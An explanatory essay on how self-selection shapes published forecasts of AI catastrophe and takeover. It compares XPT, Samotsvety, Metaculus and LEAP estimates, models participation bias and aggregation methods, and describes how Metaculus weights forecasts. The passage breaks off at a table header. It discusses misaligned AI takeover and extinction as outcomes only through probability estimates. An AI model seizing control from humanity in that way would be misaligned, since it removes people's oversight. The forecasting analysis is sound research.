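# Self-selection among forecasters of AI catastrophe

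## The forecasting groups and their estimates of AI catastrophe

Pollsters have long worried about self-selection, which occurs when the people who choose to join a group or answer a survey differ from those who don't. It can also affect forecasts of AI catastrophe, which estimate how likely advanced AI is to kill a large part of humanity or take control away from it. There are no past cases from which to compute that probability, so the published figures are the judgments of people who agreed to give one.

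Forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe differ widely. In September 2022, a team of eleven forecasters with strong records put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. A month later, 88 people, also with strong records, finished a tournament in which their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.38%. A common explanation is that people who already fear AI are more likely to join small forecasting teams and to answer questions about AI, which raises the estimates.

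Much of the suspicion of self-selection falls on effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. AI risk is one of its leading concerns, alongside global health and animal welfare, and many of the people who publicly forecast AI risk have ties to it. Some joined EA because they were already worried about AI, while others joined to support causes such as malaria prevention and heard about AI risk later.

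### Who the forecasters are

Superforecasters are people who were among the most accurate at answering short-run questions in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead, or by its successor. Most of those questions concerned geopolitics and economics. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to forecasts decades ahead.

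The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts from June to October 2022. (Some of the Institute's write-ups reverse these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, and the Institute confirmed the numbers given here in September 2025.) The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 specialised in AI. Participants forecast, argued in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for a long time, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, a measure called intersubjective accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. Forecasting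 ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

Metaculus is a public website where anyone with an account can forecast. It publishes a combined community prediction for each question, and for years it also kept a second aggregate that gave more weight to people with better track records. Its best-known figures for AI catastrophe come from a chain of questions. The first is how likely a global catastrophe is. The next, from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), is whether such a catastrophe, if it happens, will be due to a failure of AI. A later addition, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), is whether an AI catastrophe would cut the human population by 95% or more. Multiplying the answers gives a probability of near-extinction by AI, although not all the same people answered each question.

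Samotsvety is a small forecasting team. Three people started it while competing together on the forecasting site INFER, then invited others with very strong records, mostly from Good Judgment's open tournaments. A few members are also superforecasters. Samotsvety published its AI estimates after working through Joe Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI over several weekly meetings. (In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.) To combine the eleven forecasts, the organiser dropped the highest and the lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The members' answers varied widely, from 3% to 91.5%. The aggregate for the five members who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining was 14%.

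The newest source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The panel has 339 experts, and it defines "expert" more broadly than the XPT did for its AI group. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were researchers at policy think tanks.

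### The estimates, old and current

The 2026 figures come from the ninth LEAP survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their medians under slow and rapid AI progress. All probabilities in the table are for 2100. The rows above the LEAP rows are historical.

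| Group | Date | Forecasters | Outcome | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Oct 2022 | 88 | AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | Hadshar |
| XPT superforecasters | Oct 2022 | 88 | AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | 2.13% | Hadshar |
| XPT AI experts | Oct 2022 | 29 | AI extinction | 3% | Hadshar |
| XPT AI experts | Oct 2022 | 30 | AI catastrophe | 12% | Hadshar |
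| Samotsvety | Sept 2022 | 11 | Misaligned AI takeover, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | Samotsvety |
| Metaculus | 2022–23 | Hundreds, varying by question | AI failure cuts population by more than 95% | 1.9% | Hadshar |
| Metaculus | 2022–23 | Hundreds, varying by question | AI failure cuts population by more than 10% | 3.99% | Hadshar |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 | AI catastrophe, as in the XPT | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
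| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 | AI catastrophe | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | Panel of 339 | AI catastrophe | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The estimated probability of AI catastrophe fell from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026. The 2022 figure comes from 30 AI specialists, and the 2026 figure comes from a panel in which economists and policy researchers outnumber computer scientists. This difference in makeup may account for the whole change, so the fall doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

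The Institute's summary of the 2026 survey gives no superforecaster median for AI catastrophe, but it does give one for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 70%, and experts put it at 62%. Superforecasters also now expect powerful AI much sooner than they did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the median superforecaster in a survey at the end of the XPT gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. AGI here means roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour. In the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters and experts both give an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The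 superforecasters' median year is 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The two surveys define AGI differently, but hardly differently enough to explain such a large change.

Expecting AGI sooner does not necessarily mean giving a much higher estimate of extinction. In the same end-of-tournament survey, the superforecasters who replied gave a median estimate of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100, and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. On their 2022 views, even certainty that AGI would arrive by 2070 would therefore have raised their estimate only to about 1%. Samotsvety answered a similar conditional question, with nearly the same definition of AGI, and gave 38% for an existential catastrophe from AI. Most of the disagreement in 2022 was therefore about what AGI would do once it existed, rather than whether it would arrive.

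The Metaculus estimates fall between those of the superforecasters and Samotsvety, so the groups don't divide simply into cautious tournaments and alarmed forecasters elsewhere. Metaculus put near-extinction at about 2%, five times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction, while Samotsvety's 25% estimate for takeover was thirteen times the Metaculus figure. For catastrophe, Metaculus's 3.99% was less than double the superforecasters' 2.13%. Metaculus's track-record-weighted estimate for near-extinction by AI rose from 1.56% in June 2022 to 3.39% in September 2023, still far below Samotsvety's 25%. Samotsvety has said it gives Metaculus little weight on AI because the site rewards shallow forecasts on many questions.

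A good deal depends on which Metaculus number one picks, though. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, collected several that contradict each other. For a population fall of more than 95% from any cause by 2100, the plain community prediction implied 12.16% and the track-record-weighted one 3.66%. The site's busiest question, on whether humans will go extinct before 2100, stood at 0.3%. That is lower than the 1% that the median XPT superforecaster gave for extinction from all causes, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Even the plain community prediction has a ceiling. On one reading of the site, forecasters gave 30% that a global catastrophe, if it came, would be due to AI, and 45% that an AI catastrophe would be nearly total. Had they thought a global catastrophe certain, the product would be 13.5%. (A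 later reading of the near-total question, on the page for Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), is 26%, which brings the ceiling down to about 8%.)

### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

Part of the apparent gap comes from differences between the questions. Samotsvety forecast misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humanity. A takeover that left eight billion people alive would count for Samotsvety but for neither XPT question. Conversely, an AI-designed pathogen or an AI error that set off a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity without a takeover. XPT extinction is a far stricter test than takeover or the death of a tenth of humanity, because it requires that fewer than 5,000 people survive. Several XPT teams said their numbers were low mainly because some people live on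 remote islands or deep in forests, and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. The Metaculus measure is looser than it may seem, because a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive.

Estimates vary with the definition of catastrophe even within a single group. The XPT superforecasters' estimate for catastrophe is five to six times their estimate for extinction, and the AI experts' is four times theirs. Estimates are much higher under a looser definition. The 272 experts in MIT's 2026 study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave 18 of 24 AI risks each a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030. According to *New paper*, the forum post that announced the study, such an outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or other harms. The LEAP experts put the chance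 of the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters could come from forecasting different outcomes. Small probabilities compare best as odds, p/(1 − p). Samotsvety's 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction is odds of about 1 to 262, so the gap is a factor of 87. Using the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe instead reduces the factor to 15. In log-odds, which allow the gap to be divided into shares, switching from extinction to catastrophe removes about 39% of it. The true share could be larger if the superforecasters thought a bloodless takeover fairly likely, but they were not asked about takeover in the XPT. Samotsvety's condition that no other catastrophe comes first matters much less. If the chance of such an earlier disaster were 10%, dropping the condition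 would lower the 25% to 22.5%.

There is some direct evidence that a real disagreement remains. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the worried participants and 1% among the skeptics. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap doesn't measure disagreement among forecasters in general, but it does show that people can disagree this much when they answer an identically worded question.

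### Three explanations for the gap

Did the higher estimates arise because worried people took part, because taking part made people worried, or because one group forecasts better?

Selection could have brought worried people into these groups in two ways. Under selection on belief, people who already think the risk is high are more likely to join a group or answer a question. Under selection on interest, people who find AI interesting are more likely to take part, whatever they think of the risk. This raises the group's estimate only if interest and worry tend to go together. Influence after joining occurs when the group's members, reading or norms change a person's estimate. It is harder to judge than selection, because someone who changes their mind after reading a long report may have learned something or may have conformed to the group.

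A public event on AI risk at Harvard shows how hard it is to distinguish self-selection from influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before anyone had spoken and found a median estimate of about 50% for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The event cannot have caused the difference, which the study attributes partly to self-selection, along with changes in wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. But many in the audience had presumably read or talked about AI risk before they decided to attend, so some of the apparent self-selection may be the result of earlier influence.

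Forecasting skill could favour either side. The superforecasters earned their name with accurate forecasts, and within the XPT the people with the best intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of AI risk than the rest. But Samotsvety's members also have strong records, and the superforecasters have recently done badly at predicting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less.

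## How self-selection changes a group's forecast

A forecasting group can give higher estimates than the wider population because of what its members believed when they joined, what interested them, who invited them, or what happened to them afterwards. Each of these causes would produce a different pattern in members' estimates before and after they join.

### Four routes to a high estimate

Under selection on belief, members' estimates were already high before they joined, and membership doesn't change them. This selection can happen more than once. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes an essay by the economist Philip Trammell about how people investigate unusual claims. They hear a round of arguments, and those who find it unconvincing leave. The others raise objections and hear replies, and some of them leave too. In Trammell's model, how convincing an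 argument seems depends on its true strength plus a random error. Suppose each round persuades half of its hearers, purely by chance. After five rounds, about 31 of 1,000 people are left, all of whom believe the claim. If all 1,000 had stayed to the end, about 969 would have rejected at least one round.

This kind of dropout can look like persuasion. The 31 people who stayed did become more convinced as they went along, so a survey that followed only them would make it seem that the arguments persuade nearly everyone. To tell the two apart, a researcher would also have to follow the people who left.

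If members join a forecasting group out of interest, we should expect them to have known or cared more about AI beforehand, but not necessarily to have been more worried. Survey researchers have studied this kind of selection for decades. According to *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* (2026), researchers have previously argued that people who find a topic interesting are more likely to answer a survey about it. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* tests the further prediction that payment weakens this effect. If that is right, selection on interest should affect unpaid forecasting more than paid forecasting.

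AI researchers who have thought more about the subject do seem to be more worried. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers who had thought a lot about it gave a median of 9% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and those who had thought little gave 5%. The paper also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot, and 34% of those who had thought little, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. The 71% figure can't be right if the median was 5% in both groups, as another table in the paper reports. The organisers point out that thinking may improve people's forecasts, but also that people may think about AI because they are already worried.

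Recruitment through friends works differently, because its effect depends on who started the group. People tend to invite others who share their reading and opinions, so a group founded by sceptics would fill up with people who were already sceptical. Something similar can happen in expert surveys. *Expert Survey* (2025) collected the views of 53 specialists on research priorities in AI reliability and security. The organisers spread their invitations about evenly across research areas, but the replies were uneven. The organisers list network bias and the forwarding of the survey among contacts as possible reasons.

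If a group influences its members after they join, they should arrive with ordinary estimates and change them afterwards. Their estimates should also move closer together. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites an experiment in which people who could see each other's predictions made more similar ones, and notes that this can make the crowd less accurate.

The Harvard event on AI risk allows a rough comparison of selection with influence. For about an hour, the audience heard a short talk by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, followed by a longer conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, matched survey answers from 89 people before and after the event. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The mean among AI researchers in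 2023 was 16.2%, so the audience started 34 points above the researchers and rose another 6. However, selection doesn't account for all of the 34 points, and the effect of a one-hour event is a poor guide to the effect that years of membership might have.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. If earlier reading had produced the audience's high starting estimates, the well-read should have started higher than the newcomers, but the two groups' starting estimates did not differ significantly. This is evidence for selection on belief, although newcomers who choose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unlikely to be typical.

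### The participation formula

Suppose everyone in a pool of potential forecasters is either concerned or unconcerned about AI catastrophe. Real opinion is more varied, but this simplification has some basis. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they clustered around two views, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

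Let s be the concerned share of the pool, r₁ the fraction of concerned people who take part, and r₀ the fraction of unconcerned people who do. The concerned share among participants is then

s′ = s·r₁ / (s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀)

The top of the fraction counts the concerned people who take part, and the bottom counts everyone who takes part. The formula is easier to use when written in odds:

s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × r₁/r₀

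Only the ratio between the response rates of concerned and unconcerned people matters. If both groups answer at the same rate, a survey that 15% of people answer is as good a guide to the pool as one that 90% answer.

Self-selection can raise a group's forecast without anyone changing their mind. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 equally skilled forecasters, 100 are concerned and put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, while 900 are unconcerned and put it at 0.5%. If 40% of the concerned and 4% of the unconcerned take part, 40 concerned and 36 unconcerned people answer. The concerned share rises from 10% to 53%, the median forecast from 0.5% to 20%, and the mean from 2.45% to about 10.8%.

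Several smaller differences can combine to produce a tenfold difference in participation. If concerned people are five times as likely as others to receive an invitation and twice as likely to accept it, they are ten times as likely to participate. The result is about the same if they are 1.6 times as likely to continue at each of five stages. On a public website, people choose each question separately, so the difference can also vary between questions.

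Some measured ratios are much smaller. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), the organisers approached 303 experts and 76 replied. AI safety specialists made up 35.6% of the intended sample and 38.2% of the respondents, so they were about 1.12 times as likely to reply as the others. The organisers warn that the strong response from safety specialists might have made highly worried people over-represented. A ratio of 1.12 would barely change a median, but specialism is only a rough measure of worry, and the most worried specialists may have replied more often than the rest.

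Selection on interest changes the concerned share only when interest and concern are related. Suppose half of the concerned forecasters and a quarter of the unconcerned find AI interesting, and that 40% of interested people and 4% of uninterested people take part, whatever they think of the risk. Then 22 concerned and 117 unconcerned people answer, and the concerned share rises only from 10% to 16%. Interest affects participation as strongly here as belief did in the earlier example, but it shifts the group much less because many interested people are unconcerned. Interest would shift the group as much as belief did only if all of the concerned people and none of the unconcerned were interested.

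### Log-odds and ways of averaging

Forecasts can be combined by taking the median, the mean or, as Samotsvety does, the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean is easiest to work out in log-odds, which are the logarithm of a forecast's odds. A probability of 0.5% is odds of 1 to 199 and log-odds of about −5.3, while 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and log-odds of about −1.4. Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by the same factor. A move from 0.5% to 1% is about the same size as a move from 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds.

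To find the geometric mean of odds, one averages the forecasters' log-odds and converts the average back into a probability. In the whole pool the average is 0.1 × (−1.39) + 0.9 × (−5.29), or about −4.90, which converts to 0.7%. Among the 76 participants it is about −3.24, which converts to 3.8%.

The table compares the three methods. In the third row, the participation rate among concerned people is 32% instead of 40%, and the last row shows the example of selection on interest.

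| Who answers | Concerned | Unconcerned | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 0.5% | 2.45% | 0.7% |
| 40% of concerned, 4% of unconcerned | 40 | 36 | 20% | 10.8% | 3.8% |
| 32% of concerned, 4% of unconcerned | 32 | 36 | 0.5% | 9.7% | 3.1% |
| 40% of interested, 4% of uninterested | 22 | 117 | 0.5% | 3.6% | 0.9% |

The median is the least predictable of the three. With eight fewer concerned participants, it drops from 20% back to 0.5% because the concerned are no longer a majority. In a real group, where opinions are spread out, the median would change more smoothly, but it could still stay the same under mild selection and change a lot under strong selection. Selection in the second row multiplies the odds about fivefold for both the mean and the geometric mean of odds, so the geometric mean looks the most resistant only when changes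 are measured in percentage points.

Even without selection, a group's forecast depends on how its members' answers are combined. The same 76 people's answers produce 20%, 10.8% or 3.8% under different methods. The XPT figures are medians and Samotsvety's is not, so some of the difference between groups could come from how the answers were combined.

Forecasters disagree about which average is best. The geometric mean of odds has tended to score somewhat better than the plain mean on past questions. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain mean, using the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the plain mean gives 5.5%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the probability is 5.5%. The geometric mean makes more sense if each expert has seen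 part of the evidence and made some error in reading it.

### Undoing the shift

If the participation rates are known, weighting each participant by the inverse of their group's rate corrects for the selection. In the main example, each concerned participant gets a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and each unconcerned one gets 1/0.04, or 25. The 40 concerned people then count as 100 and the 36 unconcerned as 900, so the median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds all return to their values in the whole pool.

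The correction makes the group's forecast less precise. Each of the 36 now stands for 25 people, so one eccentric answer among them distorts the result more. By a standard formula for unequal weights, the 76 weighted forecasts are about as informative as 44 equally weighted ones. *Integration of former child and adolescent study participants*, which describes weights of this kind for a German mental health study, warns of the same loss of precision.

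Finding the rates is harder, because it requires information on people who did not take part. Doctors sometimes have it. For *Concordance of patient beliefs and expectations*, researchers in Germany invited 1,160 patients to complete a questionnaire about low back pain, and 147 declined. The researchers knew the age and sex of those who declined, who were older and more often men, so they could estimate how likely each kind of patient was to take part and weight the answers accordingly.

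Reweighting by age and sex works only if they account for the difference between participants and everyone else. *Causal Inference With Survey Data* sets out two common assumptions for reweighting a self-selected sample. The first is that there is a properly drawn reference sample of the wider population. The second is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, participation is unrelated to the answer. Selection on belief violates the second assumption, since people take part because of the answer they would give. Weighting by age, sex or profession would help only to the extent that these predict worry about AI.

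In an early survey of experts, the groups most likely to reply were also the most pessimistic. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 how likely an existential catastrophe was if AI came to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. At a pair of Oxford conferences on general AI, 65% replied, and their mean estimate was 24%. At a conference on the philosophy of AI, 49% replied, with a mean of 18%. Among the most cited AI researchers, 29% replied, with a mean of 8%, and in a Greek professional association, 10% replied, with a mean of 6%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the people there knew who was asking.

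Weighting the four group means by the number of people who replied gives about 17%, close to the published overall figure of 18%. Weighting them by the number of people invited gives about 12%. This second weighting corrects for differences between the groups, but not for differences within a group between those who replied and those who didn't. A different choice of groups would have given a different answer.

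Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely would not respond to their survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check, they sent personal emails to 28 people who hadn't replied, urging them to respond, and three did. Those three gave no sign that non-respondents expected AI later, but three people are very few, and the 25 who still didn't reply may well have differed from them.

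*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a more thorough attempt. To limit selection, the organisers described the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents $50. They then used public information to compare 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Neither difference seems to have mattered much, because academics and people in industry gave the same median probability of extinction, and citation counts were only weakly related to when respondents expected AI to reach human level. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so it is unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the survey. The organisers found no sign of strong selection, but they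 could compare only what public records show, which doesn't include what non-respondents thought about AI.

Without such data, one can only try out different ratios. If 53% of a group is concerned and concerned people were ten times as likely to join as others, 10% of the pool was concerned. If they were only twice as likely, 36% of it was. One can't tell from the group's answers which ratio is right.

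### How many independent opinions a group holds

A selected group may also contain fewer independent opinions than it has members. Friends who read and discuss the same reports are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Averaging their forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors they share.

Suppose the errors of n forecasters have the same variance σ², and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If m forecasters were fully independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters to which the group is equivalent:

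m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eleven forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.5 are equivalent to 11/6, or about 1.8, independent ones. A twelfth adds only about a hundredth of an independent forecaster, and however many join, the equivalent number can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which here is two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits more generally and found that they are often very low. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) discusses their result on what one more expert adds.

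The 0.5 is only an illustration, because measuring the correlation of errors about AI catastrophe would require knowing the right answer. A wide spread of estimates, like Samotsvety's, doesn't prove that the members' errors are independent, because members can disagree with one another and still all be too high or too low by a shared amount. If the errors of the 88 XPT superforecasters correlate at 0.5, they too are equivalent to just under two independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about nine, and a team of eleven is equivalent to 5.5.

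Correlation among a group's forecasts makes their average less reliable than the group's size suggests, but it doesn't by itself push the average up or down.

### Explaining an estimate and refuting it

Selection can explain why a group's forecast is high without the forecast being wrong, but critics of high estimates often conflate the two claims. In the example of 1,000 forecasters, selection fully explains why the participants' median is 20% instead of 0.5%, but either number could be closer to the truth. Reweighting recovers the opinion of the whole pool, which can be mistaken. If the 100 concerned forecasters are right, the selected group is more accurate than the pool, and reweighting makes its forecast worse.

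Selection does weaken the argument from agreement. Suppose strong evidence of danger would lead 600 of the 1,000 forecasters to say 20%, while weak evidence would lead only 100 to say so. The median of the whole pool would be 20% if the evidence were strong and 0.5% if it were weak, so an outsider who saw that median could tell which was the case. But with the participation rates used above, the participants' median is 20% either way, so an outsider who saw only their forecasts couldn't tell.

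The outsider could examine the arguments instead. In a comment on Noosphere89's post, Raemon described holding back from the case for AI risk at first, because clever people can make a false conclusion sound convincing. Over four years the critics' replies changed Raemon's mind, because they seemed to miss the main points. Noosphere89 accepted that bad replies are some evidence for the original arguments, but thought that selection limits how much anyone can learn this way. Trammell's model supports that caution. Everyone who stays to the end has accepted every step, so nearly all of them will think each critic left for a mistaken reason, whether or not the conclusion is true. Some critics' reasons really are mistaken, though, and a reader can learn more by checking each reason than by counting how many people hold each view.

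The same caution applies to low estimates. If people who find AI catastrophe far-fetched were more likely to join a tournament, its median would be lower than that of forecasters in general. People disagree about whether selection distorts the XPT or the small teams more. In either case, showing that the estimate was wrong would require more than evidence of selection, such as a flaw in the reasoning behind it or a record of similar forecasts by the same people that missed in the same direction.

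## Who answers AI questions on Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, but self-selection can still happen when people hear of the site, choose a question, or return to update an old answer. Updating matters a great deal because the published figure depends mostly on recent forecasts.

### How people find the site

Metaculus has had links to people worried about AI from the start. The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the safety of technologies such as AI. Metaculus lists effective altruism (EA) and AI among its six main subject areas. It also advertises to effective altruists. At one point in 2024, the EA Forum's *Metaculus* page listed seven posts from about six months, mostly announcements of contests and new features. In another Forum post, Metaculus said it focuses on AI, biosecurity, climate change and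 nuclear risk, which is nearly the same as the list of catastrophes effective altruists discuss most.

This outreach doesn't show who answered the questions, and no published survey appears to measure what share of the people answering Metaculus's AI risk questions are effective altruists. A Metaculus employee, christian, announced the company's first user survey in nearly three years on the EA Forum and promised to share what it learned, but Metaculus doesn't seem to have published the results. Because the survey was announced on that forum, it may have over-represented effective altruists.

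Many users now come to Metaculus by routes other than effective altruism. Metaculus (2025) reported that more than 17,000 people from over 100 countries had registered for a contest run with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, over ten times the previous year's number. Thousands of Brazilians joined in the same few days. A contest run with the blogger Scott Alexander, whose readers include many effective altruists, drew just over 3,000 people. If effective altruists once made up a large share of the site's users, their share is probably smaller now.

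### Which questions people choose

Few of the newcomers went on to forecast AI catastrophe. On the question of whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be due to an AI failure, Metaculus showed 368 forecasters in September 2024 and 468 by June 2026. Even if all 100 new forecasters came from the two contests, they would be only about one in 200 registrants. Such a small group can still be heavily selected. If 2% of worried newcomers answered and 0.2% of the others did, worried people would be over-represented tenfold relative to the others.

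Interest in AI seems to affect which questions people pick, though not always by much. When Metaculus was inviting predictions for 2025, the question on whether a catastrophe would be due to "other risks" had only 30 forecasters, less than a tenth as many as the AI version. But Metaculus reports that 188 people had forecast whether a climate disaster would cut the population by 95%, compared with the 226 who had answered the matching AI question by October 2024.

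Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tended to choose more questions than bad ones. They used a statistical model that estimates people's ability from both their forecasts and which questions they chose to answer. The choices provided information about skill beyond the forecasts themselves.

The study could help in judging AI extinction forecasters, whose forecasts nobody can score yet. If most people answering an AI extinction question also answer hundreds of others, they are probably more skilled on average than people who came for that question alone. They are also less likely to have chosen it out of worry, since they answer so many questions. But the study doesn't show that people who choose a particular question are more accurate on it, or that good forecasters prefer AI questions. It also can't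 show whether the estimates of people who choose AI questions are too high or too low.

People who answer many questions may spend little time on each. The Baseline Accuracy leaderboard adds up a person's scores across questions, and Metaculus notes that sharing a greater number of accurate predictions raises the total. A forecaster who is slightly better than chance on 500 questions can therefore outrank one who is excellent on 20. Contest prizes also grow with the number of questions answered.

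Eli Lifland, who organised Samotsvety's 2022 AI forecasts, blamed such incentives for shallow forecasting. He guessed in a footnote that under 20% of the site's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. He gave no data, and he was comparing the site with his own team, which had discussed the report. The guess is still plausible, because reading a long report for one forecast is a poor use of time for anyone trying to climb the leaderboard.

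However, the leaderboard can't explain why people answer questions about human extinction from AI by 2100. Forecasters receive scores only when a question resolves, and most of those answering now won't be alive in 2100. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will receive a score. Lifland's argument therefore applies better to short-run AI questions, such as when a model will pass some test. People who answer the long-run questions must have other reasons, such as curiosity, habit or concern, so selection on interest and belief could be stronger among them.

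Shallow forecasting doesn't obviously push estimates up or down. A hurried forecaster could copy the crowd, since the site displays the median and quartiles of other people's answers (*Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, 2023). Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question first opens, to stop the earliest answers from anchoring later ones. But copying can't be very common on the AI questions, because the answers are so spread out. In early 2025, the Metaculus quartiles for the chance that an AI catastrophe would be nearly total were 13% and 86%, so half of the weighted forecasts were at or outside those values.

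### How the site combines forecasts

Metaculus calculates the community prediction from each person's latest forecast. It orders these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side.

The weights rise steeply toward the newest forecasts. On a question with 468 standing forecasts, the newest has a weight of e^21.6, about 100,000 times the hundredth-oldest forecast's weight of e^10. The latest 28 or so forecasts hold half the total weight. A person who updates every month therefore always counts heavily, while someone who answered in 2018 and never returned has almost no effect on today's figure. If worried people update their forecasts more often than others, they can raise the published figure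 without being a majority of respondents.

Metaculus also withdraws forecasts automatically unless their owners renew them. By default, it does this after 10% of a question's lifetime, which is about eight years for a question that runs from 2018 to 2100. Automatic withdrawal has therefore had little chance to affect the AI catastrophe questions so far, and the first forecasts it removes are the oldest, which already have the least weight.

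In November 2024, Metaculus retired the Metaculus prediction, an aggregate that weighted forecasters by their track records. In the readings collected by *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, its probability of a population fall of more than 95% by 2100 was less than a third of the community prediction. This gap does not by itself show that the best forecasters were much less worried than the rest, because the Metaculus prediction also extremised forecasts, moving them further from 50%.

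Extremising has a large effect on a chain of questions. Suppose all forecasters give 30% to each of three links, which multiply to 2.7%. Squaring the odds, a fairly strong form of extremising, turns each 30% into about 16% and lowers the product to about 0.4%, even though the forecasters all agree. On questions that resolved in 2021, the two aggregates were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores (the average squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) of 0.107 and 0.108. That record gives little reason to prefer the lower extinction figure.

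### The AI catastrophe questions from 2018 to 2026

The first question in the Ragnarök series, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), is whether such a fall will happen within any five-year period. The question on AI as the cause opened two days later, and the one on near-extinction by AI in January 2019. The table gives the community predictions since 2024, with the number of forecasters in brackets where Metaculus showed it next to the prediction.

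| Date | Catastrophe from any cause | AI as the cause, if one occurs | 95% fall, if AI causes a catastrophe |
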